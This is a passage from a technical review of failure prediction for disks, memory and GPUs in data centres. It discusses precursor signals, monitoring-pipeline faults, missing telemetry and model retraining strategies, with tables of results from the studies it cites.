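| Intel Purley | 27% | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
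| Intel Whitley | 58% | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Huawei K920 | 18% | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

On Whitley, the model catches fewer than one failure in four, and even a perfect model based on correctable errors would catch only 42%. K920 has the highest such limit, at 82%, but the model falls much further short of it than it does of the limit on Purley. A platform can therefore have few sudden failures and still get poor predictions.

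The estimated benefit to customers shrinks in the same proportion. On Purley, this model prevented 65% of the virtual-machine interruptions caused by predictable errors, but about 47% when sudden errors are included. On Whitley, the figure drops from 45% to 19%.

If an operator gradually replaces Purley servers with Whitley ones, a growing share of failures will be sudden, and a recall figure that excludes them will also understate how much recall on all failures has dropped. In the table, reported recall is about a third lower on Whitley than on Purley, while recall on all failures is three fifths lower.

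On the MareNostrum 3 supercomputer, 25 of the 67 memory failures also had no logged event in the preceding day. Gu, Gu and colleagues studied more than 80,000 units of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in AI accelerators, on platforms that train large AI models. Errors tended to arrive in bursts, and the researchers concluded that prediction methods that rely heavily on past errors are ineffective for this memory. But they also found that uncorrectable errors tend to cluster within a bank, a subdivision of the memory, so the location of errors may help with prediction even when the error history is too short to be useful.

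### Twenty-one failures in a 504-GPU cluster

GPU clusters record far more than error counts, so they offer a better chance of finding a precursor, a change in the telemetry before a failure. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a search for precursors on a cluster that trained a language model in late 2025. The cluster had 63 servers, each with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Its monitoring system collected 751 metrics every 30 seconds, covering the GPUs, operating system, network, storage and job scheduler. About 305 were relevant to failures.

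Over 55 days, the researchers identified 21 failures. Thirteen were GPU hardware faults, four were servers that had become slow, and four had no known cause. The NVIDIA driver logged an Xid error code for only ten of the hardware faults. To look for precursors, the researchers needed to know which server had failed and when. The Xid code gave them both, so they analysed only those ten failures.

Sixty servers ran the same job at once, so the researchers could compare the faulty server with the 59 others. No metric stood out consistently across the ten failures. The strongest signals differed even between two failures of the same type on the same server.

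In the individual failures that the report plots, the metrics showed no clear change until the Xid code appeared. When one GPU lost its connection, the number of hardware interrupts on its server fell from about 300,000 per 30 seconds to between 70,000 and 100,000, and the number of runnable processes dropped to zero. In a memory failure, storage response times and writes from memory to storage jumped. The researchers suspect that the operating system was cleaning up after the training process had died. These changes can help staff find the broken server quickly, but they come too late to move the work off it.

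Ten failures are too few to rule out precursors. Even on a healthy server, about three of the 305 metrics would be outside the central 99% of their normal range at any moment. An odd reading before one failure is therefore weak evidence of a precursor unless it recurs before other failures of the same type, and most types in this study had only a few cases. The researchers are still working on models that combine many metrics, which might detect a pattern that no single metric shows.

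A server's earlier failures are a simpler clue. One server failed three times and another failed twice on the same day, so three of the ten failures struck a server that had already failed during the same training campaign. A predictor that used failure history could have treated those two servers as high-risk without any precursor in the metrics.

The clearest precursor came from a GPU outside the ten. When GPU memory develops a fault, the hardware can replace the affected row of memory cells with a spare. On this GPU, the count of rows replaced after correctable errors rose slowly at first, then surged from about 28 October, passed 200 within a week and eventually reached 254. The GPU never logged an Xid error, but staff replaced it on 17 November because the server no longer detected it. An alert on the surge would have given more than a week's notice. NVIDIA advises that operators can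 ignore correctable errors. The precursor analysis included only failures with an Xid code, so it left this case out.

One GPU cannot show how often such a surge leads to failure, since healthy GPUs may have surges too. But the case shows how the choice of which failures to study can bias the result. An Xid code marks an abrupt fault and is recorded by the driver only after the GPU has halted, so gradual decline may produce no code. Two of the servers that operators most often excluded from training had simply become slow. Nobody was measuring the speed of each training step, so operators noticed only when they compared whole training sessions.

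### Whether better data would raise the ceiling

A failure with no sign in one set of records may still be predictable from another. Pinheiro and colleagues suggested that performance anomalies might improve on SMART data, and Lu, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Making Disk Failure Predictions SMARTer!*, tested the idea on 380,000 disks at a large data-centre operator. They combined daily SMART readings with hourly performance data and with the location of each disk down to its server. The model had to predict whether a disk would fail within ten days. Results for their best neural network were as follows:

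| Inputs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SMART only | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| SMART and location | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SMART and performance | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Performance only | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| SMART, performance and location | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Performance data account for nearly all of the gain in recall. Some failing disks became erratic compared with healthy disks on the same server, and others showed brief, sharp spikes, in some cases days before they failed. If the result holds elsewhere, many disks that fail with clean SMART counters are predictable.

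The gain may well be smaller in practice. The operator had more than two million disks, but the study includes only those with all three types of data, over about 70 days. The researchers also split the data into training and test sets at random instead of by date, so the test does not measure how well the model would predict later failures.

One of the performance inputs is a status code whose values include "error", "hang" and "only read". Lu and colleagues kept readings from the failed state out of the inputs, but a disk that hangs several days before staff replace it has arguably already started to fail. Some of the improvement may come from detecting such disks early, which helps operators but is different from predicting a failure in a disk that still works.

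Faster sampling of the same counters looks less promising. Lu and colleagues plotted hourly readings of 12 SMART values for a randomly chosen failed disk from Baidu, and none changed noticeably in the 477 hours before the failure. In their own data centre, more frequent SMART readings did not necessarily improve predictions. They report that SMART values often change only a few hours before a disk fails, especially for failures that are hard to predict. Backblaze reads its drives once a day, so hourly readings might turn some of its same-day or missing warnings into a few hours' notice, which is enough time to save a checkpoint but perhaps not to copy a large disk.

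More detailed error records can help predict memory failures. The 2023 study by Yu and colleagues used the positions of the wrong bits within each memory access as well as the number of errors. Adjacent wrong bits were more closely linked to later uncorrectable errors than the total number of wrong bits was. Using such features, their model improved F1 by up to 15% over an earlier method based on risky bit patterns. But these details are recorded only when a correctable error occurs first, so they cannot help predict sudden errors. Temperature, age or workload might help predict those, but neither Huawei study could test this because both had excluded the affected modules from their data.

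There is evidence that some GPU failures have usable precursors. ByteDance's predictor caught 11 of the 26 memory faults in its test, using telemetry broadly similar to that collected from the 504-GPU cluster. The two results are compatible because a model that combines many weak signals can predict failures even when no single metric is reliable.

If a model finds a pattern in field records that also holds for new failures, that type of failure is predictable. Failing to find such a pattern does not prove that the failure is unpredictable, because any limit on prediction accuracy estimated from the records applies only to the measurements, sampling rate and definition of failure used. The records also mix hardware that gave no sign of trouble with hardware whose warning the monitoring system never recorded, as can happen when a GPU disappears from the telemetry before anyone knows it has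 failed.

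## Field evidence on the monitoring that feeds the predictor

A reading passes through several other programs before it reaches a failure predictor. A collector on each machine reads the counters, a transport service sends them to a central store, and feature code turns the stored values into the model's inputs. Much of this software is often older than the predictor, and engineers can change any part of it without changing the model.

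Backblaze's *Drive Stats Data Deep Dive* describes one such chain. Every few minutes, an old C++ program on each storage server writes the drives' SMART values to a file, although the public data contain only one snapshot a day. Central hosts bundle the files, and a series of programs adds details such as the drive model and data centre. The engineer who took on the system in 2020 found little documentation and little practical knowledge of the code. Moving the system to a new host reset the dates on the source files, so the programs treated their earlier results as out of date and spent weeks recalculating data back to 2013. Backblaze now attaches version numbers to the results. If a number is missing, the program prints a warning and treats the result as current, which prevents another needless rebuild but would also let outdated data through.

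### Fields that vanish or change meaning

According to Amer and Long, Backblaze's files originally had 40 SMART attributes, and the number grew to 45 in 2015, 62 in 2018 and 87 in 2021. The first 40 are still there, so a model trained on them can keep running. But code that finds a field by its position in the row may break, because a new column moves every field after it. In its guide to the data, Backblaze tells users to check for such changes every quarter.

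Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing years in which the fields stayed the same. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025), which evaluates ways of choosing among earlier models, uses only the data from 2015 to 2017, partly for this reason. Operators cannot choose their data this way, and results from those years do not show how well a predictor works when fields are added or removed.

Losing a field can do more harm than gaining one. Backblaze's files have no value for an attribute that a drive does not report, but feature code may fill the gap with a zero, which is the healthiest possible value for an error counter.

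The meaning of a counter's values can also change while its name stays the same. Amer and Long compared each drive's power-on hours with the calendar. On 21,404 of 504,656 drives, a later reading disagreed with the earliest one by more than 45 days and 10% of the elapsed time. The largest group was Seagate drives whose counter dropped by about 78,200 hours late in life, apparently because it had passed its maximum and started again. A model that uses age as an input would treat a nine-year-old drive as almost new. A check that only tests whether values are in a permitted range would accept the new reading, because it is plausible in itself.

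Names also change. In the same files, 3,322 drives appear under more than one model name, mostly because of a doubled space. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that identifies which part of a broken server needs repair. An update to one platform added the prefix "nvfdpilot-" to the name of an input, "gpu-pcie-bus-error". A model that looks up each name in a fixed list would have learned nothing about the new one. Wen and colleagues use a language model to turn the names into vectors, and those for the old and new names had a cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This helps with renamed inputs, but not with a counter whose meaning changes under the same name.

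Updates also reach a fleet gradually. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes a network card in a very large operator's own data centres. New firmware once took over 60 days to reach 90% of the fleet and over 120 days to reach the rest, while a newer rollout tool takes less than four weeks. If an update had broken a counter during the slower rollout, the fleet-wide share of missing readings would have risen by at most 1.5 percentage points a day on average. An operator who compared firmware versions could have seen the fault on the first few machines.

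The damage from a lost input depends on how many others the model has. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) reports that setting 50 inputs to zero at once in a recommender system reduced live performance by 0.83%, compared with 0.37% when engineers phased them out. A disk predictor that relies mainly on five error attributes has far fewer inputs to make up for a lost one.

### Slow polling and missing readings

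The polling interval limits which changes a predictor can use. A collector that reads a temperature every ten minutes will usually miss a two-minute spike. A collector that reads an error counter at the same interval will still record the total, but not whether the errors came in one burst or steadily.

Readings also go missing, and at Alibaba they went missing more often on disks that failed. Han and colleagues counted a day as missing when none of a disk's SMART attributes arrived. Across 15 disk models, failed disks had no data for 13% to 30% of days, and healthy disks for 6% to 16%. Among failed disks with missing data, 44% of those from the most common model had sent nothing for at least ten days before their trouble ticket, as had 23% of those from a second vendor's leading model. Some of these disks may already have stopped working, in which case the ticket was late.

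Missing readings may warn of a failure, and ByteDance's predictor includes them among its features. But readings also go missing because of network faults, software upgrades and human mistakes. Alibaba sometimes suspends disk monitoring during special commercial events to reduce the load on its servers. A model that had learned to treat missing data as a sign of a failing disk could then raise false alarms across the whole fleet.

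Filling the gaps also carries risks. Repeating the last known value can make a declining disk look unchanged. Interpolation, which estimates missing values from the readings on either side, works better on historical data. *Large-scale End-of-Life Prediction of Hard Disks in Distributed Datacenters* (2023) used it for a Seagate model that lacked 70% of its SMART attributes before February 2014, and the prediction error fell. Han and colleagues fit smooth curves through the gaps in their training data. A live system can't fill a gap in the latest days this way because it has no later reading. Unless this is accounted for, a model trained on complete curves will have to make predictions from incomplete ones.

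Public data may understate how often monitoring records are missing. In the two Backblaze disk models that Han and colleagues checked, failed disks were missing only 0.3% and 1.3% of their daily records.

### Different features in training and in live use

Training–serving skew is a difference between the values a model received in training and those it receives in production. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) notes that using the same feature code in both places removes one cause of this skew, but that a correctly computed value can still be out of date.

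The effect can be large. In a hypothetical case, engineers train a disk predictor on daily snapshots, using the increase in each error counter since the last reading as a feature, and then connect it to a collector that reads the counters every five minutes. Each increase now covers five minutes instead of a day, so for a disk that gains 288 errors a day, the feature averages 1 instead of 288. The model will probably miss the failure, even though every reading is correct and on time.

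Late data cause a less obvious mismatch between training and live inputs. *USDB* (2026) describes the storage behind ByteDance's recommender systems, where engineers often saw a model improve in offline tests and then do worse with live users. A main cause was that the offline and live inputs differed. Some events arrive minutes or hours late, so the archive used for training can contain records that the live model did not have when it made its prediction. A failure predictor could have the same problem if a failing server sends its last log lines only after a reboot. ByteDance's system saves part of what the model received at prediction time, rebuilds the rest from history, and filters out records that arrived after the prediction.

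An ordinary test on held-out data cannot find a fault that exists only in the live code. *Harbormaster* (2026), on a system that detects unusual ship movements, includes a drill with such a fault in the live feature encoding. The faulty model got a perfect score on the held-out test, which the researchers had built to guarantee that result. It then failed a shadow comparison, a trial run in the live system before the model's output counts, with a mean difference of 0.61 against a limit of 0.05. The drill used synthetic data and a toy model, so it shows how a held-out test can miss such a fault but not how often real systems have one.

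### GPUs that drop out of the telemetry

The loss of telemetry may be the clearest sign of a failure. Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026), in *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, studied this at GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen. NVIDIA's monitoring software provides each GPU's temperature, power draw, clock speed and other values, and a second program provides values for the server. The monitoring system Prometheus collects these values at regular intervals and records how long each collection, or scrape, took, whether it succeeded and how many values it returned. The job scheduler logs when a server leaves service. A health check runs every 30 minutes to detect faults such as a GPU that no longer responds.

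The centre's operators kept a catalogue of incidents from January 2025 to early February 2026, and 69 of them involved GPUs. Only 15 of those had complete telemetry. The researchers concentrated on seven cases in which a GPU had "fallen off the bus", meaning that the server had lost contact with it, although the catalogue classifies 24 incidents this way. Five of the seven had usable data. All five came from two servers, and two of them happened 90 minutes apart on the same morning, so those two may share a cause.

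Bidollahkhani and colleagues found no stable change in temperature, power, clock speed or utilisation before the GPUs disappeared, although one case had some temperature and utilisation activity. The clear signs were that the GPUs' metrics vanished and the scrapes returned fewer values.

Imprecise incident dates limit both findings. The catalogue gives only the day of each incident, which is sometimes the day staff noticed it. For the five cases, the researchers therefore set the time of failure to when the number of values per scrape dropped. By that definition, telemetry always disappears at the time of failure, so the study cannot show whether it disappeared before or after the GPU broke.

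The data are also sparse, with one reading every ten minutes. The researchers looked for numeric precursors by comparing a 30-minute baseline, which contains about three readings, with the five minutes next to the failure, which contain at most one. A precursor that lasted a few minutes could easily have gone unrecorded. The search on the 504-GPU cluster used readings taken every 30 seconds, so it is better evidence that some GPU failures have no obvious precursor.

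The researchers also tested whether signals about the monitoring itself improve early warning. They used about a year of data from seven servers with 28 GPUs, divided into one-hour windows that started ten minutes apart. Each anomaly detector could raise an alert in only 1% of the windows. With GPU features alone, an Isolation Forest, which scores readings by how easily they can be separated from the rest, gave an average lead of two windows. Adding the monitoring signals raised the average to seven windows and the median from zero to 1.5. A simpler detector based on distance from the normal value averaged 1.7 windows with or without the monitoring signals.

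These leads are earlier notice of unusual temperatures, not of failures. The centre had no precise failure labels, so the researchers defined a "weak event" as at least three consecutive windows in which a measure based mainly on temperature drift was in its top 1%. They state that such events do not represent GPUs that fall off the bus, so the test does not show whether the monitoring signals would give earlier notice of those failures.

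Even the gain for temperature events is uncertain. The reported averages are consistent with a sample of only six events, in which case one event accounts for 29 of the 42 windows of lead. Random alerts would also produce some lead by this measure, averaging about 2.5 windows if 17 runs of alerts were scattered over the test's 8,000 windows. Those 8,000 windows are only about 2% of the year's total, so the average lead of seven windows may not equal 70 minutes.

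A more practical use of missing telemetry is to trigger an alert. On 12 June 2025, a server's GPU metrics disappeared at about 07:30, but the health check did not detect the problem until many hours later. An alert on the missing metrics could have notified staff that morning and stopped the scheduler from sending new jobs to the server, but it could not have saved a job already running on the lost GPU.

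Such an alert detects a failure that has already happened, so it should be measured by its delay after the failure, not by lead time. The two are easy to confuse when labels come from tickets. If the June incident had been labeled with the time of the health check, an alert at 07:40 would have appeared to predict the failure hours in advance. The Alibaba disks that had ten days of missing data before their tickets could cause the same error on a larger scale.

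### Faults that monitors miss

Some components keep reporting while they work badly. In a gray failure, a subtle fault harms the applications that depend on a component, but the system's failure detectors may miss it. Li and Huang (2024), in *Gray Failure*, a talk on cases at Microsoft Azure, call this difference "differential observability". They argue that major cloud breakdowns tend to come from such faults rather than from components that stop completely.

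Gray failures affect both a predictor's inputs and its training labels. If the inputs come only from the component's own counters, they may not reflect the slow responses that applications experience. If the health checks pass, the component is labeled healthy in the training data, so the model learns to treat the failure's symptoms as normal.

Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, examined why monitors at Microsoft missed incidents or caught them late in 2022. They classified 579 repairs to monitoring that engineers had made after incidents. The main reasons were as follows:

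| Reason | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Nobody had set up a monitor, although the data existed | 40% |
| The necessary measurements were missing or unsuitable | 18% |
| The alert rule was wrong, such as a threshold set too high | 13% |
| An existing monitor did not cover the case | 10% |
| The monitor had a configuration bug | 6% |

The last category includes monitors that failed to switch to a new version of a metric, the same fault as a predictor that keeps reading an old counter. The share of such bugs grew as services matured and came to depend on more components. Wrong alert rules were less common than missing monitors, but 41% of the incidents linked to them led to outages, compared with 26% for missing monitors.

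Monitors detected 96.7% of all incidents across 306 services, and the study includes only cases that led to a completed repair, so these shares do not measure how often monitors fail. In the study, incidents that monitors missed and customers reported took about 10.7 times as long to detect as those that monitors caught.

Monitoring is particularly likely to miss failures when a new service reuses monitors built for older ones. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in these services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Many of the monitors were adapted from tools designed for other kinds of service. But almost half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

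### How teams watch their deployed models

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work with machine-learning systems. Of these, 77% monitored their systems in production: 47% mainly used automated tools, 19% relied on manual monitoring and 9% on complaints or other feedback from users. For 40% of respondents, finding and fixing a problem took from three days to more than a week.

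User feedback helps little with silent degradation in a failure predictor. A user whose job crashes will report the crash but cannot know that a model should have predicted it. Manual monitoring has a similar weakness unless somebody compares failures with earlier alerts.

The survey does not measure practice among operators of failure predictors. The researchers recruited people through social media, direct messages and a paid panel, and two thirds of respondents worked in teams of ten or fewer. The paper also cites another survey, of 188 practitioners, which found that most production models had no monitoring. Both results can be true, because a person who monitors one model may leave several others unmonitored.

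Respondents complained most about extra work, including false alarms, and the difficulty of setting up monitors. Checks on a predictor's inputs therefore need to be few and easy to interpret, or staff may start to ignore them.

### Checks on the pipeline

Teams can detect most of the faults described above without failure labels. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues lists freshness, completeness, agreement with the expected fields, and training–serving skew among the properties that teams monitor before data reach a model. More than half of the reviewed sources that present an approach or tool include no formal evaluation. Trials have not yet shown how many missed failures the following checks prevent, so the argument for them is based on the faults they would expose.

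| Check | What the operator compares | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | The age of each machine's newest reading when the model scores it | An old value sent with a new timestamp |
| Field presence | Field names, types and units against the list used in training | A field that keeps its name but changes meaning |
| Missing rate | The share of absent values before any filling, for each hardware model and firmware version | Gaps that the collector has already replaced with zeros |
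| Live features | Saved live inputs against the same features recomputed with the training code | A mistake that both versions share |
| Test signal | The score and alert for a known input against the expected result | Faults on machines or firmware that the test does not cover |

Simple rules can detect some of the remaining problems. Power-on hours should never fall or rise by more than 24 a day, so comparing each reading with the previous one would catch the Seagate counters that restarted. Statistical drift tests may catch other changes in what a metric means.

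A test signal checks the whole path from collector to alert. The operator stores telemetry from a past failure that the model predicted correctly, sends it through the collector at regular intervals under the name of a test machine, and checks that the expected alert arrives within a set time. The operator must keep the test machine out of the training data and make sure that its alerts do not trigger real mitigation. A mixed fleet needs more than one test machine, because a firmware update can break a counter on only one type of server. A successful test shows that the system can still recognise an old failure, but not that it can recognise new kinds.

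If a check finds that necessary inputs are missing or too old, the predictor should output "no valid score", because a low score would suggest that the machine is healthy. The operator can then count failures on unscored machines as misses, just as sudden memory errors count against recall on all failures. If 20% of failures happen on unscored machines, a recall of 0.5 on the remaining failures is 0.4 overall. At Alibaba, failed disks had more missing data than healthy ones in 14 of the 15 models, so the share of failures without a valid score could be well above the share of disks without one.

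## Historical records replayed in time order

A predictor with complete and correct inputs can still lose accuracy because the hardware and its workload keep changing. To measure this loss, researchers replay old records as if the data were arriving for the first time. They train a model on the earliest records and test it on the next period. Then they move forward one period, either update the model or leave it unchanged, and test it again. Repeating the replay with different update rules shows how well each rule would have worked.

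A replay is a stricter test than a random split, which mixes past and future data. Dória and Campos point out that most studies of online failure prediction use random splits within a single workload. In their view, training on one workload and testing on another without retraining is even more demanding.

Lyu and colleagues compared update rules on three public records:

| Record | Event to predict | Cases | Periods | Share of cases that fail, by period |
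|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google cluster, 2011 | A job fails | 627,000 jobs | 28 days | 0.5% to 3% |
| Backblaze disks, 2015–2017 | A disk's count of sector errors rises within a week | 41 million samples | 36 months | 0.01% to 0.19% |
| Alibaba GPU cluster, 2020 | A job fails | 701,000 jobs | 8 weeks | 21.5% to 39.1% |

The researchers trained the initial models on the first half of each record and used the second half for testing. They ran each combination of model and update rule 100 times and averaged the results, because training is partly random.

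### Changing workloads and ageing hardware

The failure rate in the Backblaze record fell from 0.19% in January 2015 to 0.01% in April 2016, then rose to about 0.09% by the end of 2017. It changed slowly, so neighbouring months had similar rates and the large differences were between months far apart.

The Google record was much less regular. The number of jobs jumped to over 43,000 on day 18, about twice the daily average. Failure rates differed considerably between some neighbouring days, such as 18 and 19, but were almost the same on days 1 and 26. Lyu and colleagues looked for repeating patterns and found no significant correlation between one day's failure rate and the rate any number of days later. The Alibaba record also changed greatly from week to week.

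The likely reason is that disks wear out gradually, while job failures depend on what users submit. If a team submits a faulty program a thousand times on Tuesday and fixes it on Wednesday, Wednesday's jobs will resemble Monday's more than Tuesday's. The Google models are especially vulnerable to such changes because their inputs include the user's ID and the job's name. These inputs help a model recognise jobs that have failed before, but they help less when new users or programs arrive.

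A prediction model's age is therefore a reasonable guide to how outdated it is for disks, but a poor one for jobs. However, Amer and Long explain that even in the disk record, the effects of drive age and calendar time are difficult to separate, because drives get older while newer drive models enter the fleet. Backblaze's fleet can also change suddenly. In June 2016, the number of samples dropped by more than 25%.

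### Five ways to update a model

Lyu and colleagues tested five strategies:

- **No update.** The model trains once, on the first half of the record.
- **Periodic retraining.** A new model replaces the old one after every period. It trains on the latest 14 days of Google data, 18 months of Backblaze data or four weeks of Alibaba data.
- **Retraining on a drift signal.** The new model uses the same amount of data, but only replaces the old one when a drift detector reports that prediction errors have changed. The study compared three detectors, called DDM, PERM and STEPD.
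- **Ensembles over time.** Each period gets its own small model, and the models vote on new cases. One method, SEA, gives every model an equal vote and replaces the weakest. Another, AWE, gives more weight to models with low errors on the latest data.
- **Online learning.** The model adjusts itself as new cases arrive, without starting again. The study included a single tree of this kind (a Hoeffding tree), an adaptive random forest, and AUE, an ensemble of such trees.

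The first four strategies work with any type of model, so the researchers applied each one to logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs), a single decision tree, a random forest, a small neural network, and boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones.

They measured performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen failing case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

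### What updating gained

The next table gives the overall AUC for four of the strategies. The number in brackets is how many times the DDM detector led to retraining. Periodic retraining took place 13 times on the Google data, 17 times on Backblaze and 3 times on Alibaba.

| Record and model | No update | Periodic retraining | Retraining on DDM signal | AWE ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 (2) | 0.67 |
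| Google, single tree | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 (3) | 0.93 |
| Google, random forest | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 (3) | 0.96 |
| Google, neural network | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 (2) | 0.89 |
| Google, boosted trees | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 (3) | 0.95 |
| Backblaze, logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.85 (5) | 0.86 |
| Backblaze, single tree | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 (6) | 0.86 |
| Backblaze, random forest | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 (3) | 0.88 |
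| Backblaze, neural network | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 (4) | 0.87 |
| Backblaze, boosted trees | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.88 (5) | 0.88 |
| Alibaba, logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 (0) | 0.55 |
| Alibaba, single tree | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.68 (1) | 0.76 |
| Alibaba, random forest | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 (1) | 0.80 |
| Alibaba, neural network | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 (1) | 0.71 |
| Alibaba, boosted trees | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 (1) | 0.81 |

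Periodic retraining raised AUC by 1.5% to 10.3% on the Google data, 3.8% to 25.4% on Backblaze and 3.1% to 8.5% on Alibaba. The largest gains on Google and Backblaze came from logistic regression, the weakest model. Even with monthly retraining on Backblaze, logistic regression only matched a random forest that had never been updated. On the Google data, the outdated random forest was better than any retrained logistic regression, single tree or neural network. An operator with a weak model may therefore gain more by switching to a better type of model than by retraining.

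The random forest's AUC on the Google data rose only from 0.96 to 0.97, but this is still a useful gain because the share of failing and healthy pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order fell from about 4% to about 3%. On the Backblaze data, the same model's share fell from about 14% to 10%.

Retraining also made performance steadier. For the Backblaze random forest, the standard deviation of monthly AUC divided by its mean was about 46% lower with retraining.

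Some updates lowered AUC in the next test period. On Backblaze, between two and five of the 17 monthly updates did so, depending on the model. For logistic regression on the Google data, nine of the 13 daily updates did, yet overall AUC ended up 10.3% higher than without updates. Lyu and colleagues conclude that an update can improve predictions later even if it makes them worse at first. The way overall AUC is calculated may also explain part of the gain. It pools the cases from all test periods, so it depends on whether a model's scores stay comparable from day to day as well as on how well the model ranks each day's jobs.

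An operator who times updates well can retrain much less often. For the Backblaze random forest, three retrainings triggered by the DDM detector gave the same AUC as 17 retrainings. But the PERM detector triggered only one retraining of that model, which left AUC 0.3% lower than with no retraining.

Lyu and colleagues also tested a rule that retrains only if the new model will do better in the next period, which is impossible to know in practice. On Backblaze, this rule improved the random forest's AUC by 4.7%, compared with 3.8% for monthly retraining. It improved the neural network's AUC by 7.0%, slightly less than the 7.8% from monthly retraining, because each decision is based only on the next month and not the months after it. Better timing would therefore have added little to AUC on these disks, though it could have avoided many retrainings.

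### Where ensembles and online learning worked

The AWE ensemble did best with single trees, and on the Alibaba data it also did best with random forests and boosted trees. Lyu and colleagues suggest that it helped less elsewhere because random forests and boosted trees are already ensembles. This cannot fully explain the results, because the study's largest gain over periodic retraining came from boosted trees on Alibaba, where AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.81. That gain was measured on only a few weeks of test data, so it may not hold over a longer period.

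The results for online learning depended mainly on the record:

| Record | Hoeffding tree | Adaptive random forest | AUE | Best retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Backblaze | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Alibaba | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

AUE was the best strategy on Backblaze, but on Alibaba all three online models did worse than a single tree that was never updated. The researchers suspect that models that learn in small steps can cope with the gradual change in the Backblaze disk data but not with the sudden swings in the Alibaba job data.

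*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) replayed data from the same three sources to compare random forests trained on a recent window with those trained on the full history. AUC was the same for Backblaze, 1% higher with the recent window for Alibaba, and at most 1.5% higher with the full history for Google. The Google record covers only 29 days, so its recent window may have been too short.

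### What updating costs

Lyu and colleagues measured computing time on a single processor core. For the random forest on Google data, two weeks of daily retraining took five hours in total. Retraining only when DDM signalled drift took 1.4 hours. The AWE ensemble took 40 minutes because each new model trains on one day of data.

Ensembles and online models take longer to make predictions. For the Backblaze random forest, predictions took about four minutes with periodic retraining and 72 minutes with AWE. AUE took 24 minutes to train but 17.6 hours to make predictions. Spread over 18 months of disk data, AUE's prediction time is about two minutes per day, which is acceptable if an operator scores disks once a day but would be a larger burden for a predictor that runs every five minutes.

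Periodic retraining is inexpensive. The most expensive case, the neural network on Alibaba data, took 28 hours, which would cost about $14 at the study's price of $0.504 an hour for a cloud server. The paper reports costs in the thousands of dollars because it multiplies the time in seconds by the hourly price.

Retraining also uses little energy. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues estimated that even daily retraining on the Google data would use 11.1 million joules a year, or about three kilowatt-hours. They found that drift signals could cut the energy for retraining by up to about 40%, but the best detector for the Google data would save a quarter of a kilowatt-hour.

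A poor detector can miss changes or signal them too often. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues used detectors that compare the model's inputs and need no failure labels. On the Alibaba data, one detector never signalled a change, so the model was never updated and its AUC was at least 4% below that of the updated models. On the Google data, two other detectors signalled so often that they used more energy than daily retraining.

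The main cost of an update is probably the staff time needed to check the new model, put it into service and watch its results. Lyu and colleagues listed these tasks but did not measure them, so the study cannot show whether fewer updates would save an operator much money.

### Reusing old models

Periodic retraining replaces older models with newer ones. If a workload returns to an earlier state, one of the discarded models may suit it better than the newest. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* tests this idea on the same three records with four of the five model types, leaving out boosted trees.

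The study compares several ways to choose a model for the next period:

- Test the old models on the latest period and use the best one.
- Find the past period whose inputs most resemble the new ones, and use the model that did best in that period.
- Use the model with the most confident predictions, which requires no labels.
- Treat the majority vote of all the models as the truth, and use the model that agrees with it best. This needs no labels either.

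The researchers also used an oracle as an upper limit, a hypothetical method that uses the true outcomes to pick the best model every time. The oracle did better than periodic retraining for all four types of model on Backblaze and for all except the random forest on Google. The difference on Alibaba was not significant, perhaps because few old models were available.

The practical methods were less successful. Some beat periodic retraining for logistic regression and neural networks on both Google and Backblaze, and one beat it for single trees on Backblaze. None beat it for random forests on any record. An operator who already uses a random forest has little reason to adopt these methods yet, although the oracle's result on Backblaze suggests there is room for improvement.

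Recent models were usually the safest choice. The first method cannot fairly test the newest model, because that model was trained on data from the latest period. When the researchers changed the rule to select the newest model whenever the second newest ranked first, performance improved in most cases.

The confidence method worked with logistic regression and neural networks on Google data, but on Backblaze data it never did better than periodic retraining. It is also risky when error counters wrongly read zero, because an old model may then predict with high confidence that every disk is healthy.

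### Daily learning on disk data

An earlier system, StreamDFP, combined online learning with drift detection to predict disk failures. Han, Lee and colleagues, in *Toward Adaptive Disk Failure Prediction via Stream Mining*, tested it on four disk models from Backblaze and one from Alibaba, with about 250,000 disks.

In each of the four month-to-month comparisons between January and May 2019, 13 of the 24 SMART attributes in the Alibaba data changed distribution. Among failing disks alone, only one attribute changed between January and February, but 15 changed between March and April. An operator counting changed attributes across the whole fleet would have got 13 both times, although the signs of failure were stable in the first comparison and shifted in the second. The record contains only about 1,000 failures, so the test could have missed smaller changes among failing disks.

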